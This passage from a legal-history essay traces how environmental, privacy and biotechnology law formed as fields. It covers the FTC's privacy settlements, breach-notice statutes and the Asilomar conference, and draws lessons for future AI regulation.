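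Lazarus thinks lawyers' ambition explains only part of the field's origin. Damage to an ecosystem often appears far away and years later, so Lazarus argues for much tighter limits on how people use their property than the old tort rules imposed. Lazarus therefore supports Ruhl and Salzman on the need for a new field, and Tarlock on who created it.

### The statutes, and how fast they took hold

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. It requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of their major actions and to consider alternatives. The duty is procedural, so agencies do not have to choose the least harmful alternative. According to Tarlock, the public administration scholar Lynton Caldwell, one of the Act's architects, expected agencies to comply once Congress had told them to and was watching them. His generation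 of reformers had not planned for constant lawsuits.

Lawsuits came almost at once. In April 1970, a judge relied partly on NEPA to hold up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. The leading case concerned a nuclear power station under construction at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had adopted rules that let its hearing boards ignore environmental questions other than radiation unless somebody raised them. In July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that these rules did not meet the Act's requirements. The commission had to weigh the environmental effects itself, and courts would check that it had done so. The commission rewrote its rules instead of appealing.

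The courts had therefore defined NEPA's duty within 19 months of Nixon signing the act, slightly faster than they defined the immunity in Section 230. They could move quickly because it was simple to check whether an agency had studied a project's effects. The duty also bound the government, which could not easily claim that compliance was technically impossible. Companies were still affected through the licences they needed.

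A substantive duty on companies took much longer to take effect. The Clean Air Act, which Nixon signed on 31 December 1970, required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. Nixon had set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) earlier that month from programmes in several departments. The companies said they could not meet the deadline, and in 1973 the EPA gave them an extra year. Congress then postponed the deadlines again, and the original standards did not fully apply until the early 1980s. By contrast, the EPA set the Act's first national limits for common air pollutants within four months of the signing.

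The Clean Air Act allowed any person to sue a polluter who broke an emission limit, or to sue the EPA for failing to do something the Act required. These citizen suits, which most later environmental statutes also allow, can get a law enforced even if the regulator would rather wait. Sax had written a broader version for Michigan, whose 1970 act let citizens sue to protect air, water and other natural resources. In 1972 the Sierra Club, a conservation group, won a citizen suit that forced the EPA to protect air that was already cleaner than the national limits. Ruhl and Salzman call citizen suits the engine of enforcement for the part of the Endangered Species Act that makes agencies assess their effects on protected species.

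Scholars disagree about how much of this law is substantive. Tarlock's *Is a Substantive, Non-Positivist United States Environmental Law Possible?* describes American environmental law as almost entirely procedural, with few real limits on decisions that harm the environment. This description fits NEPA but understates the effect of the Clean Air Act. Aagaard's *Environmental Law's Heartland and Frontiers* (2015) reports that EPA rules prevent hundreds of thousands of early deaths a year.

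Both agree that major environmental lawmaking stopped. Congress passed the core statutes between 1969 and 1980, and Aagaard counts no major innovation since 1990. No side dares to reopen a statute, even for a sensible repair, because it might lose something it values. Agencies have therefore had to deal with climate change under laws written for smoke and sewage.

Environmental law gained its own institute, journal and practice guide at almost the same time as the statutes. The Airlie House conference had a bibliography of 358 articles that counted as "environmental", and one of its papers was James Moorman's outline of federal environmental law for practising lawyers. The conference also endorsed a plan for a monthly journal of statutes and cases. The Environmental Law Institute, which would publish it, was founded on December 22, 1969, ten days before Nixon signed NEPA, and the first issue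 of its *Environmental Law Reporter* appeared in January 1971. The journal's staff adapted Moorman's outline into a guide, the *Primer for the Practice of Federal Environmental Law* (1971).

Frank Grad's *Environmental Law* appeared in 1971, as did the second edition of Daniel Mandelker's casebook on the urban environment. Eva Hanks, Dan Tarlock and John Hanks published their casebook in 1974. Bar associations formed sections for the new specialists, including one in California that gave Sax its first lifetime achievement award in 2014, shortly after his death. By then environmental law was influencing the subjects it had drawn on. Administrative law, which Cannon's stepfather had recommended over environmental law, now depends so heavily on environmental cases that, as the law professor Heinzerling has observed, one could teach it using them alone.

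### Two explanations and one forecast

Ruhl and Salzman test their model on environmental law and on environmental justice, which concerns whether pollution falls mainly on poor and minority communities. The 1970s statutes aimed to reduce the total amount of pollution, and their drafters gave little thought to who lived near what remained. In the early 1980s an African American community in Warren County, North Carolina, fought plans for a hazardous waste landfill there. Studies then showed that such sites tended to be near minority and low-income neighbourhoods. An assumption behind the statutes had proved false, and a new field formed around the problem. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address it.

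The model fits both stories, but Ruhl and Salzman knew how they ended, and in hindsight it is easy to conclude that a body of law had to give way because it did. The crucial third step is also a judgement. They accept that nuisance law might have adapted through class actions, special courts or paying lawyers who brought suits in the public interest, and say only that there was a "strong sense" that this would not be enough. Some scholars still dispute that conclusion.

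The model also doesn't predict when a field will form, which limits its use for forecasting AI law. In his dissent in *Boomer*, Jasen cited a 1911 California case about cement dust. According to Legal Planet, law journals were covering water pollution by 1920 and air pollution by 1949. Harm had strained the old law for decades before anyone held a conference about it, and most of the field then formed in about five years.

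Environmental justice is also a weaker success than it looked in 2013. Clinton's order created no rights that a court could enforce, and Congress never passed an environmental justice act to replace it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The domestic ocean law of the United States is harder to explain with this model, though the international law of the sea is an old and recognised field. By a 2006 count that Ruhl and Salzman cite, twenty federal agencies administered 140 ocean statutes, with separate regimes for fishing, shipping, oil and gas, mining and marine mammals. Each regime was meant to settle conflicts within one industry, and none dealt well with conflicts between industries. Two national commissions reported that ocean ecosystems were suffering and called for a more unified approach.

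Ruhl and Salzman judge that the oceans pass the first two steps and that nearly everyone agrees the current arrangement is poor, yet no field has formed. They say the existing regime is too entrenched to change. President Obama created a national ocean policy by executive order in 2010, but Trump replaced it in 2018. Entrenchment is a sensible explanation, but it is not one of the three steps, so someone applying the model to the oceans in advance would have wrongly predicted a new field. A lack of entrenchment may also help explain why environmental law succeeded, since in 1970 there was no strong federal pollution agency to defend its territory.

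Ruhl and Salzman made one real forecast, about climate adaptation, which means coping with the effects of climate change rather than limiting the change itself. Many scholars expected it to transform the law. To test this idea under conditions that favored it, they imagined a coastal American city and its surroundings under severe warming, with flooded waterfronts, saltwater in the aquifers, failing crops and fish that had moved elsewhere. They found that most fields of law would hardly be affected, but six would come under real pressure: environmental, water, land use, agricultural, insurance and coastal property law. All six had adapted to large changes before, and Ruhl and Salzman thought they could do so again. For instance, conservation areas could protect biodiversity in general when particular species move away, and insurers could rewrite their policies.

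They concluded that climate adaptation law would not become a distinct field "without some active intervention", and argued for intervening. Deciding whether a city should build a sea wall, raise its buildings or move inland cuts across every field, and large-scale migration within a country may belong to no field at all. They proposed common procedures rather than a code of adaptation rules, since one place needs protection from floods and another from drought. One possibility was a version of NEPA that would make agencies assess whether a project leaves people more vulnerable, helps them recover, and shares the benefits fairly.

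Thirteen years later, the forecast has held up in the United States. Haig (2025), in *Enlisting Private Law to Regulate Private Climate Adaptation Failure*, reports that federal support for adaptation has fallen sharply. He suggests that state and local governments should sue property owners whose failure to adapt endangers the people around them, using nuisance and negligence, the same law that pollution supposedly outgrew.

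Scholars still argue over whether climate change adaptation law exists as a field. *Climate Change Adaptation Law*, a chapter in a 2021 book of debates on climate law, reports that many are sceptical because most adaptation consists of carrying out older policies on development, the environment or human rights. Mayer (2021), in *Climate Change Adaptation and the Law*, argues that it should not be a field, partly because nobody can reliably attribute a particular disaster to climate change. The *Research Handbook on Climate Change Adaptation Law* is in its second edition, but its topics include tort, insurance, water and marine law, so it roughly resembles a "law of the horse", a collection of rules from other fields that happen to apply to one subject.

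Governments have been more active than courts on climate adaptation. *Climate change adaptation laws and policies* (Chan, Mehryar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 countries and found that national laws and policies on adaptation had grown and diversified. The duties they create can be hard to enforce. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set objectives for adaptation. The government's statutory advisers found its third adaptation programme far short of what was needed, and Friends of the Earth and two individuals challenged it in court. The High Court dismissed their claim in 2024 (Francis Taylor Building, *Climate Change Adaptation*).

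The European Union may be about to intervene in the way that Ruhl and Salzman wanted. Its 2021 climate law already imposes a general obligation to keep making progress on adaptation, but in February the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change (2026) called the efforts so far fragmented and largely reactive. The European Commission's *European Climate Resilience Law* (2026), proposed in October, is meant to fix those problems. EPRS's *European integrated framework for climate resilience* (2026), a European Parliament briefing from September, said the law would make the EU and its member states name a "risk owner" for every major climate risk in key sectors. American scholars had complained in 2011 that no agency would ever own the problem. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, and the World Resources Institute's *EU Climate Resilience Framework Sets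 the Right Direction* (2026) warns that its effect will depend on money and accountability.

If the proposal passes and a field forms around it, the forecast will still not be wrong, because a statute is an intervention. But environmental law was an intervention too, and Ruhl and Salzman count it as a success for the model. The forecast could probably have been refuted only if judges and practitioners had built a field of adaptation law on their own. It was also a safe forecast, since most subjects never become fields. Ruhl and Salzman give the example of rain, which causes many lawsuits but is not a legal specialty.

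## The view that regulators and compliance staff build the field, and the history of privacy law

Environmental lawyers organised first, and Congress gave them statutes to work with almost at once. By contrast, Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. Yet by about 2010 large American companies employed privacy executives, published privacy policies and worried about breaking rules that appeared in no statute. Two pairs of law professors explain this by looking at the officials who enforce the law and the company staff who handle compliance.

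In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, played the leading role in developing privacy law. They say its settlements with companies work like common law because lawyers study them and advise clients accordingly. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers, the executives who decide how a company handles personal data. The officers said that formal rules on notice and consent explained little of what they did. They tried to work out what customers expected and build that into products. The outside pressures they said mattered were the FTC and state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches.

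The accounts fit together because a regulator that teaches by example needs someone in each company to read the examples. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose their nine officers as leaders in the field, so the interviews show what the best companies did rather than the average one. On this view, AI safety duties could take shape in settlements and compliance manuals years before a legislature writes them into law.

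### From a broad rule to an industry norm

The process starts with a broad rule. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and in 1938 let it act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test mentions personal data. The FTC could not easily add detail by regulation, because a 1975 statute required it to hold hearings with cross-examination first. In 2010 two lawyers said that it had not made a rule that way in 32 years.

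Other areas of law did little for people who objected to what companies did with their data. Solove and Hartzog describe an Illinois court that rejected a claim against American Express for selling cardholders' names to merchants. The court reasoned that the sale did not deprive cardholders of any value their individual names had. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines passed passenger records to the government. Passengers sued for breach of the airlines' privacy policies and lost, mainly because they could not show financial loss.

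Websites had begun to post privacy policies voluntarily, partly to persuade Congress that legislation was unnecessary. About 2% of sites had some privacy notice in 1998, and by 2001 nearly all of the most popular commercial sites did. The FTC reasoned that a company deceived its customers if it broke its published promises. It announced its first internet privacy settlement, with the web-hosting company GeoCities, in August 1998.

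A small case from 2004 shows how a settlement becomes a norm. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to share customers' information without their consent. It rented marketers that information, including the ages and sexes of customers' children. Later it rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the new version to data it already held. The FTC called the rentals deceptive and the retroactive change unfair. Gateway settled without admitting wrongdoing and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

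The FTC published its complaint and the proposed order and invited comments before making the order final. Any lawyer who read them could tell clients not to apply a new privacy policy to data they had already collected without asking the customers. Neither Congress nor a court had set that rule. Once enough companies followed the advice, it became normal practice in the industry, and a company that ignored it looked careless.

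Solove and Hartzog show that lawyers read the FTC's orders closely. Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, read each one as soon as it came out. Joel Winston moved from the FTC to private practice and was surprised to find lawyers searching every word for "hidden messages". Toby Levin, a senior FTC lawyer until 2005, said the agency meant its orders to guide every company in a similar position. If an order attracted too little attention, the agency might bring more cases or send warning letters.

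Companies almost always settled FTC privacy complaints. The agency had brought just over 170 by early 2014, and only one had led to a judicial opinion. Companies had little to lose by settling, because the agency usually could not fine them for a first offence and settling required no admission of wrongdoing. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, also said that staff would not bring a close case.

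The orders' terms placed a lasting burden on companies. Of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 had provisions lasting 20 years, and many required regular outside assessments. At the time, a company that broke an order could be liable for up to $16,000 per violation. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million for breaking one, about five hours of its 2011 revenue.

The orders also became more demanding. Early ones mostly required companies to keep their promises. By 2011, Google and Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program", which meant putting named employees in charge, identifying risks, training staff and paying independent assessors. In effect, the regulator was ordering companies to employ the kind of people Bamberger and Mulligan had interviewed.

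### Scattered rules from 1890 to 1974

Privacy law was already about a century old when the FTC took it up. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Newspapers were printing gossip, and new cameras could photograph people without their cooperation. Warren and Brandeis argued that judges already protected privacy under other names, for example by stopping someone from publishing another person's letters. Hartzog, in an essay for the *University of Chicago Law Review*, credits the article with making privacy a legal term of art.

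Courts were slow to recognise a right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertisements without her permission. The state legislature banned the practice the next year, and Georgia's supreme court recognised a right to privacy in 1905. In 1960 William Prosser, the leading American scholar of tort law, sorted some 300 decisions into four wrongs: intruding on someone's private affairs, publicising private facts, portraying a person in a false light, and using a name or likeness for gain. Judges adopted his list, but a company that quietly compiles a record of a customer's purchases usually commits none of the four.

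The law on government surveillance developed separately. FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz placing bets. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Constitution, even though nobody had entered the booth. The decision restrained the police but not businesses.

Congress first regulated a data industry with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act let people see and dispute what credit bureaus held on them, limited who could buy the reports, and made the FTC the enforcer. Three years later, a federal advisory committee on computer records proposed five "fair information practices". Under these, no system of personal records should be secret, and people should be able to see and correct their records. Organisations should get consent before reusing data for a new purpose,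 keep the data reliable, and guard against misuse.

These principles gave the subject something like the common pattern that Aagaard looks for in a legal field. A credit bureau, a hospital and a tax office all hold files on people who cannot see how those files are used, while a bugged telephone booth and a gossip column have little in common except the word "privacy". But when Congress turned the principles into law in the Privacy Act of 1974, it applied them only to federal agencies, although the Act's sponsors had also considered covering companies and creating a privacy board. Congress then legislated one industry at a time, with laws for cable companies in 1984 and video rental shops in 1988, followed by laws on health records, children's data and banks.

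### Europe's general statute

European governments applied much the same principles to everyone. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and other governments soon followed. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive required each member state to regulate both companies and public bodies and to set up an independent authority to enforce the rules.

The directive also gave the FTC more work. It barred companies from sending personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, and EU regulators did not think the United States qualified. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles, and the FTC would treat a broken promise as deception. The EU's highest court struck down the agreement in 2015.

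The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, has applied since 25 May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue and requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Germany had required companies to have such officers since 1977. Compliance staff therefore matter in Europe too, but mostly because legislators required them. The view that regulators and compliance staff build the field fits American history much better.

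The view also works best where a regulator already has a broad power. Solove and Hartzog attribute the FTC's rise partly to luck, since it was the obvious candidate each time Congress or a treaty partner needed an enforcer. The FTC's broad power was itself general law, written long before the web existed. Easterbrook's side could fairly claim the early FTC cases as a success, but it would have to explain why contract and tort, the general law it usually praises, did so badly.

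### How a duty to report led to a duty to protect

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, who did not hear about it for weeks. The legislature responded with the country's first breach-notice law, which came into force on July 1, 2003. It requires a business or state agency that loses control of certain personal data, such as names together with Social Security numbers, to tell the affected Californians without unreasonable delay.

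This duty is procedural. A company with terrible security could comply fully by writing to its customers after each theft. But the law did not apply to encrypted data, so a company could avoid these embarrassing letters by encrypting its files.

The law soon affected people outside California. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, admitted that criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts with it and bought people's files. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. Officials in other states then demanded the same for their residents, and ChoicePoint eventually notified more than 160,000 people. In 2006 it agreed to pay the FTC $10 million in penalties, largely under the 1970 credit reporting law, and $5 million for the victims. Other states copied California's statute, and by 2018 all fifty had a similar law.

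Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft across states that had adopted breach-reporting laws at different times, and estimated in 2011 that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by only about 6% on average.

A separate duty to protect the data developed at the same time. California began requiring businesses to keep "reasonable" security in January 2005. The same year, the FTC settled with BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of discount stores from which thieves had stolen customers' card details. For the first time, the FTC treated poor security as unfair in itself, without accusing the company of breaking a promise. Wyndham was the first company to test that theory in an appeals court.

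Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords, failed to use firewalls at critical points, and did not properly watch for intruders even after the first attack. The FTC sued in 2012, and Wyndham asked the courts to throw out the case.

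In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), Wyndham argued that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. It said that if the FTC could police passwords, the agency could also sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped would hardly deserve immunity. Wyndham also argued that the FTC had not told it which security measures the law required. The judges answered that it needed only fair notice that the statute could apply to it. The statutory test is whether a practice's likely harm outweighs its benefits, and after hackers had broken in twice, Wyndham had reason to know that its practices might fail.

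The decision allowed the case to proceed but did not find that Wyndham had broken the law. Wyndham settled four months later. It paid no fine but agreed to maintain a security programme for card data, with annual independent audits, for 20 years.

The FTC then lost a similar argument about how precise its orders must be. A billing file with details of about 9,300 patients had leaked from LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, through file-sharing software on an employee's computer. The FTC ordered LabMD to adopt a reasonable security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD had to do or stop doing, so no court could enforce it. The agency has since written more specific orders.

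About 12 years after the first breach-notice law, an appeals court confirmed that a federal agency could punish careless security, but what counts as careless is still only partly settled. California's attorney general tried to define it in a 2016 report on data breaches, which listed 20 technical controls, such as keeping an inventory of devices, and treated failure to use those that applied as a lack of reasonable security. Since 2020, Californians whose unencrypted data was stolen because of poor security have been able to sue for $100 to $750 each without proving any loss, so a lawyer can give a client a figure for the possible damages.

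California has now returned to procedural rules. Regulations under its general privacy law took effect in January 2026 and phase in new duties until 2030, including security audits and assessments of risky uses of data (Alston & Bird, 2025). Businesses above certain thresholds must have their security audited every year and certify to the state's privacy regulator that they have done so. For the largest, the first audit period starts on January 1, 2027, according to *The Essential CA Privacy Update Series Part 3* (Kim and Bellamy, 2026). An audit sets no limit on risk, but these auditors can check businesses against an existing security duty, which California did not have for private businesses when it first made them report breaches.

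California's legislature and the FTC each had to take a further step to turn the reporting duty into a security standard. Regulators, journalists and victims' lawyers learned from the notices which companies had lost data, and the FTC could then ask how it had happened. If companies had kept their breaches secret, there would have been far fewer cases from which to build a standard.

### What settlements cannot do

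A settlement is a contract between the FTC and one company. It does not bind other companies, and usually no judge has examined the facts or the legal theory. Solove and Hartzog concede this but reply that, in practice, the FTC has been consistent and lawyers treat its orders as precedent. They add that outsiders can comment before an order becomes final and commissioners publish dissents.

Critics think this is too generous. Michael Scott, a law professor, wrote that the FTC's security cases were "seemingly filed at random". Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek argued in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014) that case-by-case enforcement had failed to define the FTC's other main power, over unfair methods of competition, and that the agency should publish formal guidelines. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security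 Cases* urged the FTC to move closer to a true common law approach.

The Wyndham judges agreed with the company that the consent orders were of little use for learning what the statute required, since the orders admitted no liability and mostly dealt with future conduct. But the judges thought the FTC's complaints were informative. An earlier complaint, against a card-processing company, described failures very like Wyndham's. A settled case therefore shows what the FTC will attack, which is mostly what clients need to know. It doesn't show what a court will uphold, and *LabMD* shows the danger of assuming that a court will side with the FTC.

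While *Wyndham* and *LabMD* were pending, Solove and Hartzog saw both cases as challenges to the whole system. In *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection* (2014), they argued that the FTC's authority was broad enough for what it had done and could go further. They qualified that optimism in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge, but Not Without Help From Congress* (2019), written with the law professor Chris Jay Hoofnagle. Facebook had just agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order, and critics said even that was tiny compared with its profits.

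Congress has not passed the online privacy law that the FTC requested in May 2000. A bill for a general privacy statute passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D dated October 2026, still opens its part on American law with the heading "No Comprehensive Federal Statute". The Supreme Court also weakened the FTC in 2021 by ruling that the agency could no longer use its usual route through the courts to make companies repay consumers.

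The FTC's success may have made a federal privacy statute less likely. Steven Hetcher, a law professor whom Solove and Hartzog cite, argued in 2000 that the agency got websites to respect privacy by threatening to ask for legislation if they didn't. Companies improved their policies to avoid a law, and Congress mostly left them alone. If that is right, settlements can create working norms and also remove the pressure to write them into statute. About twenty states have since passed general privacy laws, starting with California in 2018, so companies can have general privacy duties even without a federal law.

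### A profession with its own exams

Privacy compliance staff organised early. In 1999 the internet advertising company AllAdvantage appointed what is usually called the first chief privacy officer. In 2000 privacy officers founded the association that became the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). From 2004 it offered an exam open to lawyers and non-lawyers, and it later added exams in managing a privacy programme and in privacy technology. It now also certifies people in AI governance.

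Law schools had begun a little earlier. Richard Turkington, George Trubow and Anita Allen published a privacy casebook in 1992, and Solove and Marc Rotenberg published the first edition of theirs in 2003. An annual conference for privacy law scholars started in 2008.

Recognition as a legal specialty came last. In the North Carolina State Bar's *New Privacy and Information Security Law Specialty*, Matthew Cordell, a North Carolina lawyer, recalled taking the IAPP's American exam in 2015 to show clients that he knew the subject, because no bar offered a way to do so. In September 2017, North Carolina's supreme court approved the first state specialty in the area. Cordell chaired the committee that set it up, and the first specialists qualified in 2018.

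The North Carolina State Bar's *Standards for Certification as a Specialist in Privacy and Information Security Law* require applicants to have averaged at least 400 hours a year of work in the field over five years. Applicants must also pass the IAPP exam and a three-hour exam on state law.

In 2016 the IAPP asked the ABA to accredit its certificate for lawyers, but it had to withdraw the proposal in 2017 after some delegates complained that it did not define privacy law. When the IAPP supplied a definition, they objected that it was too broad. Supporters answered that family law and criminal law also cover many different rules. At the debate in Vancouver in February 2018, the chair of the ABA's specialisation committee reminded delegates that her committee could judge only whether the IAPP met its standards, and had no power to rewrite the definition (ABA Journal, *Privacy law specialty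 certification program narrowly approved after spirited debate*, 2018).

Privacy law became the fifteenth specialty the ABA had accredited (Hulefeld, *Sidley Austin jumps on ABA accreditation opportunity; you can, too*). Applicants had to pass three exams, including one on ethics, complete 36 hours of legal education in three years, and supply five references (Indiana Lawyer, *ABA approves ‘privacy law specialist’ designation*). Only about half of the state bars recognised ABA-accredited certificates, so the title was worth more in some states than in others.

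California took longer. Practitioners asked the state bar for a specialty, and in September 2021 it set up a 13-member group to study the idea. According to the Daily Journal's *Can you keep a secret?*, the group had to decide whether there was enough need and interest, and whether the subject was "appropriately defined" for a specialty to be useful. The group consulted the IAPP and North Carolina. The bar gave preliminary approval in May 2025, invited public comment, and adopted the final standards in May 2026. It will accept applications from January 1, 2027.

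The California Courts Newsroom's *California State Bar Approves Privacy Law Specialization Certification* (2026) calls privacy law the bar's first new specialty in more than 20 years. In an earlier notice, the bar dated the previous one to 2008. Either way, the bar certified no new specialty while privacy was becoming a routine concern of large companies.

Under the State Bar of California's *The Standards for Certification and Recertification in Privacy Law*, an applicant needs 100 points for work done in the past five years. Most matters are worth five points, whether the lawyer advised on compliance, negotiated a contract's data terms or helped a client respond to a breach. Long lawsuits and government investigations earn up to 15. Litigation and government investigations can each supply up to 65 points, and every other category up to 35. A lawyer who handles neither lawsuits nor government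 investigations needs 20 matters from at least three categories, an average of four a year. That seems a low requirement compared with North Carolina's 400 hours.

Applicants also need 45 hours of approved education in the previous three years and must pass an exam. The exam does not exist yet, so for up to two years experienced lawyers can qualify without it. They need 150 points, 15 hours of education on the planned exam topics and five references. Specialists must requalify every five years, which requires 60 more hours of education.

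The bar's stated reasons were that privacy law had grown in importance as disputes over data, cybersecurity and new technologies multiplied, and that clients needed a way to find qualified lawyers. The plan also had to pay for itself, and in its *Proposed Standards for Certification and Recertification in Privacy Law* (2025), the bar expected to spend $75,000 on the exam and collect $250,000 from about 500 first applicants. Sharon Klein and Victor Sandoval, lawyers at Blank Rome, predicted in *California's New Privacy Law Specialization Is a Pragmatic Move* (2025) that companies might use the certificate to choose among firms bidding for their work. Klein co-chairs the firm's privacy practice and, like most people who ask for a new specialty, has an obvious interest in the certification.

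Demand for the title elsewhere has been small. Minnesota accredits the IAPP's certificate, and the Minnesota Board of Legal Certification's *Annual Report 2025* counted nine certified privacy specialists in the state, up from three in 2019. The number of certified specialists of all kinds fell from 819 to 560 over the same period. Surely far more than nine Minnesota lawyers do privacy work, which suggests that most of them find clients without a certificate.

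Under California's list of qualifying work, a lawyer earns points for building a compliance programme after a client has signed a consent order, and for helping a client notify people of a breach. Both kinds of work exist because of the FTC's settlements and the 2003 breach law, the two pressures that chief privacy officers described to Bamberger and Mulligan. The state's newest rules also require named individuals to sign certain privacy filings under penalty of perjury, according to the IAPP's *Now it's personal*.

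## The view that scientists and existing agencies act first, and the history of biotechnology law

The FTC could build privacy rules out of settlements because Congress had already given it broad power over companies. No agency had comparable power over genetic engineering in the early 1970s, and the first rules came from biologists. Some writers treat biotechnology as a good model for governing a risky new technology. The few people who can use the technology at first agree to hold back, and their funders turn the agreement into guidelines. Once products appear, agencies regulate them under statutes written for other purposes. On this view, a statute written for the technology itself comes late or not at all.

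Writers on AI often cite the example of a February 1975 meeting of molecular biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, presents it as proof that risky research can go ahead under careful controls without holding back science. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* explains that self-governance appealed to the scientists partly because it avoided a "chaotic patchwork" of federal legislation. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory safety, makes the strongest claim, that by being proactive "scientists avoided restrictive legislation".

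### The pause and the vote

Recombinant DNA is DNA combined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. He might then have put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

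The method soon became much easier. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two researchers in California, used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends. By 1973 they had joined two pieces of DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and inserted them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

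In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

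The pause lasted about seven months, until Asilomar. Berg chose the guests, about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists. Sixteen journalists came after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Most sessions were technical, but on the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the scientists' experiments. According to Alexander Capron, another law professor on the panel, who recalled the meeting 50 years later, the lawyers warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in" and who would know less about the work (Connecticut Public, 2025).

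Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, writes that the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement that allowed most research to resume if the precautions matched the risk. These precautions included using weakened organisms that would probably die outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the statement, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the 1974 appeal. Fear of lawsuits and federal inspectors therefore contributed to the best-known act of scientific self-restraint.

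### Why the guidelines bound only funded research

An NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, which needed no special engineering, to P4, an isolated facility with air pressure that kept organisms in. They also prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment.

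Congress had not given the NIH power to regulate laboratories, so the agency could only make the guidelines a condition of its grants. *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, pointed out that the guidelines lacked the force of regulations and did not cover industry. A drug company that spent its own money could ignore them. In January 1977 the Patent Office offered faster examination to inventors who declared that they followed the guidelines, but it let them depart from the guidelines to protect trade secrets. After complaints from Congress, it suspended most of the scheme in March.

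The guidelines were soft law, but university scientists had to take them more seriously because they could lose funding for breaking them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The ethicist LeRoy Walters reports in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years.

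Several existing statutes came close to covering private laboratories. A federal committee reviewed them in March 1977, found gaps in each, and recommended a new law. The workplace safety act did not cover state employers, so it left out state universities. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 largely exempted research. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act allowed the government to act against communicable disease, but the government would first have had to conclude that the new organisms might make people ill.

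### A city ordinance that companies came to like

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the first strict rules that also applied to companies. In June 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned from a newspaper that Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for this research. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended by four months, and appointed a board of residents that included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. The board recommended allowing the research with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and created a city committee to oversee the laboratories.

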